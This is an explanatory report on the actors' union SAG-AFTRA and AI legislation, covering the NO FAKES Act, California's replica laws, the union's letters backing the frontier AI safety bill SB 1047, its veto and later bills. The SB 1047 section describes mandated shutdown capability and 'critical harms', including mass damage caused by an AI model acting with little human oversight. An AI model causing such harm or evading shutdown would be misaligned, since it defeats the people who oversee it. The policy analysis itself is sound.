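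The committee approved the bill on 18 June by a unanimous voice vote, according to Manfredi (2026), *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, an account of the meeting by the public affairs firm Cogent Strategies, reported that the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt still raised First Amendment concerns. Alex Padilla, a Democrat from California, drew attention to the obligations on platforms.

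On 30 September, Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) connected the move to a long quarrel between Cruz and Blackburn over how to regulate AI, so free speech may not have been his only reason. One senator can stop a bill when its supporters seek unanimous consent, but not when the leadership is willing to give it floor time.

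The NO FAKES Act was still blocked in late November 2026, when Bryan Lourd, the head of Creative Artists Agency (CAA), was still urging Congress to pass it (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). As of early December 2026, it has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What would happen to state laws

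The Act would pre-empt state claims over replicas in expressive works such as films, songs and games. It would exempt laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas, as well as state laws that existed on 2 January 2025. The latter exemption would cover AB 2602 and AB 1836, which took effect on 1 January 2025.

Later laws are less secure. New York's 2025 law on the use of dead people's likenesses could lose some force where it covers replicas in expressive works. The rules on labelling synthetic performers are probably safe, because a synthetic performer is not a replica of anyone.

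The larger drawback for the union is that the Act would prevent states from later giving actors stronger claims over replicas in films. California and New York might otherwise do so, as they have been much friendlier to the union than Congress has. In exchange, the union would get protection in all 50 states. This looks like a good trade for performers in states with weak laws, but a more doubtful one for those in Los Angeles.

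### Who else wanted these laws

It is hard to tell how much SAG-AFTRA influenced any of these laws. The union campaigned for the two California laws of 2024, and Newsom signed them at its headquarters. His choice of venue is reasonable evidence that he wanted the union's members to notice, but weaker evidence that he would have vetoed the bills without its support.

Credit for the NO FAKES Act is even harder to assign. In 2024 the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn listed SAG-AFTRA as an endorser alongside the three largest record companies, CAA and another big talent agency, OpenAI, IBM, Disney and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios. The union had been on strike against several of these companies less than a year earlier.

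The NO FAKES Act's other supporters had their own reasons to like it. OpenAI and IBM get protection for general-purpose tools. Agencies can earn commission when their clients license replicas. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue over a replica of its artist, but the union gets no such power to sue over replicas of its members. In *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), the RIAA, the record industry's trade association, also pointed to support in the White House's 2026 framework for AI legislation.

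Of all the provisions, the exemption for union contracts looks most like SAG-AFTRA's work, but the studios also had good reason to want it, because it frees them from the ten-year limit on licences. AB 412 is a better test of the union's own strength, since AI developers opposed it, and it passed only one house in 2025.

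## The letters on SB 1047 and frontier AI

SB 1047 was on Governor Newsom's desk in September 2024 along with the two replica bills, but it would have given actors no new rights over their voices or faces. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it to prevent disasters involving frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) uses the word "deepfakes" only where the legislature's lawyers summarise an existing law.

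### What the bill required

The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to a company that trained such a model further, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing figures, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

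The bill's safety duties concerned "critical harms", which were far more severe than a fake video of an actor. They included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by an AI model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct would be a serious crime for a person.

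SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer would have had to publish the plan, with redactions, and show the attorney general the full version on request. The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

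The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company that published a model for anyone to download did not have to be able to switch off the downloaded copies.

A developer could face the main fines only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could then seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an order to stop the violation.

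The whistleblower rules are the part of the bill closest to ordinary union business. A developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not punish them for it. The rules covered contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

### The union's letter

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Newsom had until 30 September to decide. SAG-AFTRA wrote to urge him to sign, as did the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women. The Verge made the three letters public on 11 September in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), a day after the union had used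 X to ask for support for the bill.

In its letter, the union accurately described the bill's purpose as testing for and guarding against disasters such as attacks on infrastructure and the development of bioweapons. Turning to its own members, the union wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" and cited deepfake pornography made without consent and the theft of performers' likenesses. It concluded that policymakers had a responsibility to protect its members and the public, and called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

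This argument has a large gap. A pornographic video with an actress's face pasted into it is very little evidence about whether a chatbot can help make a bioweapon. The bill would not have helped the actress either, since a face-swapping program costs far less than $100 million to train. The letter works better as an argument about who should regulate AI. AI had already harmed performers while the industry was largely regulating itself, and the union was asking Newsom not to rely on self-regulation where the possible harm was much greater.

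The union was taking a small risk by writing when it did, because the two replica bills still needed Newsom's signature.

### The artists' letter

On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published their own letter to Newsom. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) named Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes and Ava DuVernay among the other signatories. The union's leaders, Fran Drescher and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, signed too. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reported that the secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, and 12 members of the national board, including Sean Astin, also signed.

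The signatories thanked Newsom for the replica bills, which he had signed a week earlier, and wrote that SB 1047 was different because it was "about protecting everyone". They relied on a letter from more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies, who had warned that the most powerful models might soon widen access to biological weapons. The employees' warning is better evidence for this bill than the union's experience with deepfakes. The signatories also reminded the governor that they had voted for him. One signatory, J.J. Abrams, had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign.

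The Verge counted 18 other federal and state AI bills on the union's legislation tracker for 2024, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. It reported that SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its own industry.

The signers had different fears. Astin argued in a separate letter to Newsom that no other bill would regulate the largest language models and the computer clusters behind them. The comedian Adam Conover, another supporter, called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing" but thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks.

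### The veto

Newsom had already signaled his doubts. At a technology conference in mid-September, he expressed concern about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers and asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical. A person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some of them felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected that he had signed the replica bills with great fanfare to make people think he had dealt with AI, and would then veto the "big one". Others still trusted him. The suspicion fits the order of events, but an anonymous account of what some signatories felt is poor evidence of what Newsom intended.

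Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need to act without Congress.

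The objection about small models is serious, and the bill's drafting made the problem hard to fix. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had described the $100 million threshold as a reassurance because only the legislature could change it. That protected small companies, but it also meant that regulators could not have extended the bill to a cheaper model that proved dangerous. Still, this is mainly an argument for another law on small models, and the veto left the large ones without these rules as well.

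His complaint about basic functions is weaker. The same duties would have applied whether people used a model to plan dinner or to run a power station, but they were duties to prevent critical harms, and the developer would have written one safety plan for the model rather than a new one for each use.

In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of groups opposed to the bill argued that its basic mistake was to regulate the development of models instead of their misuse. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group, was among those who objected to the bill's effect on open-source AI. It argued that developers would be held liable for harm caused by models that other people had built from theirs, and that nobody would then dare to publish a large model.

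This was partly right. If Meta had published a model and a criminal had combined it with hacking software, the result would still have counted as a derivative of Meta's model. If the model had contributed materially to a disaster, a court could have asked whether Meta had taken reasonable care to prevent it. But the bill did not make Meta liable for everything its model was used for. A court would have considered the quality of Meta's safety plan, how well Meta had followed it and how it compared with other developers' plans.

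Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Anthropic, which would probably have been subject to it, judged after amendments that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two AI pioneers, supported it.

### Why an actors' union joined in

The union said it supported the bill because of its experience with AI, and its leaders repeated this outside the letter. Jason George, a board member who had helped negotiate the 2023 contract, told The Verge that actors were "the canaries in the coal mine" and had become acutely aware of how much AI would change. This is the best-documented explanation, but it only explains why the union was paying attention to AI, not why it chose a bill about weapons and cyberattacks.

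Distrust of large technology companies would explain that choice better, since SB 1047 targeted them. Individual members expressed plenty of it. After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt, in *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, told readers to "follow the money" and blamed lobbying by technology companies and their investors. They also wrote that AI was threatening actors' livelihoods. But they were speaking for themselves. The union had been lobbying alongside OpenAI for the NO FAKES Act that same summer, so any distrust did not stop it from working with these companies when their interests matched.

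The bill's sponsors also worked to recruit well-known supporters. Their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, asked creators and influencers to post short videos and offered them talking points and draft scripts, so at least some of the celebrity videos may have been less spontaneous than they looked. After the veto, the sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) offered journalists interviews with Fisher, Astin, George and another board member, Frances Fisher, in their press release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

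None of this shows that the sponsors were behind the union's letter. The campaign page links to The Verge's story about that letter, so this version of the page came after the letter. The Verge's anonymous source said that one of the signatories wrote the artists' letter. Most likely, the sponsors found union leaders who were already worried about AI and gave them a bill to support, but no public document shows who approached whom.

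The sponsors of SB 1047 also listed the service workers' union SEIU, the food and retail workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters. Since ironworkers, for example, have no digital replicas to protect, the support of so many unions suggests motives broader than Hollywood's troubles, perhaps solidarity or a general wish to see technology companies regulated.

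### Labour after the veto

Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and Wiener used their recommendations in a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and not retaliate against whistleblowers. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but sets no particular standard for managing such risks. It also creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, which removed one of the main objections to SB 1047.

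It is unclear whether SAG-AFTRA took a position on SB 53. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, quotes researchers, company founders and a children's media group in support of the bill, but no union. A press office chooses whom to quote, so unions may have supported the bill too. It is also unclear what position, if any, SAG-AFTRA took on New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

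The wider labour movement focused much of its effort on AI in the workplace. In 2025 California unions backed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, but Newsom vetoed that too. In 2026 the California Federation of Labor Unions backed another bill on employers' automated decisions, which had cleared three Senate committees by mid-May, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026). At a news conference criticising employers' use of AI to replace or monitor workers, the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, warned that Newsom would face questions about AI if he sought national office, according to the California State Senate's *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence*.

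These bills depend on states being free to regulate AI. The AFL-CIO, the federation SAG-AFTRA belongs to, wrote to Congress in 2025 to oppose a ban on state AI laws. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such ban from a budget bill.

### Two positions in March 2026

In March 2026 SAG-AFTRA signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which goes well beyond SB 1047. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. They also call for off-switches on powerful systems and legal liability for developers. For executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, they want criminal penalties, whereas SB 1047 relied on civil lawsuits.

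The AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the American Federation of Teachers also signed. The individual signatories range from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and include SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett.

The declaration covers so much that it is hard to tell from the union's signature how strongly it feels about superintelligence. Actors have more obvious reasons to like other parts, such as labels on AI-generated content and the opening warning about a race to replace humans "as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions". However, organisations could sign with reservations, as the Project Liberty Institute did by adding a note that the liability provisions needed more work. SAG-AFTRA's entry has no such note.

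On 26 March the union also welcomed the White House's new policy framework for AI, which takes nearly the opposite position on regulation. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the framework as a set of non-binding recommendations to Congress that warns against vague standards and open-ended liability. The framework asks Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*). The law firm Alston & Bird identified state laws regulating AI development as a particular target. SB 1047 would have been such a law, and SB 53 may be one.

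Kornick (2026), in *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy as 'protections for human creativity'*, quoted the union's statement at some length. The union praised Trump's AI framework for recommending that courts settle copyright disputes over AI and for the idea that workers must share in AI's benefits. It strongly supported the framework's call for a federal law on replicas and urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. None of the quoted passages mentions pre-emption.

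The union had good reason to be polite, since the White House was offering support for the law the union most wanted from Congress. It also had less to fear from pre-emption than other unions, since the NO FAKES Act would leave California's two replica laws in place. But if Congress followed the framework's advice, it could pre-empt a future state bill like SB 1047 before any governor could sign it.
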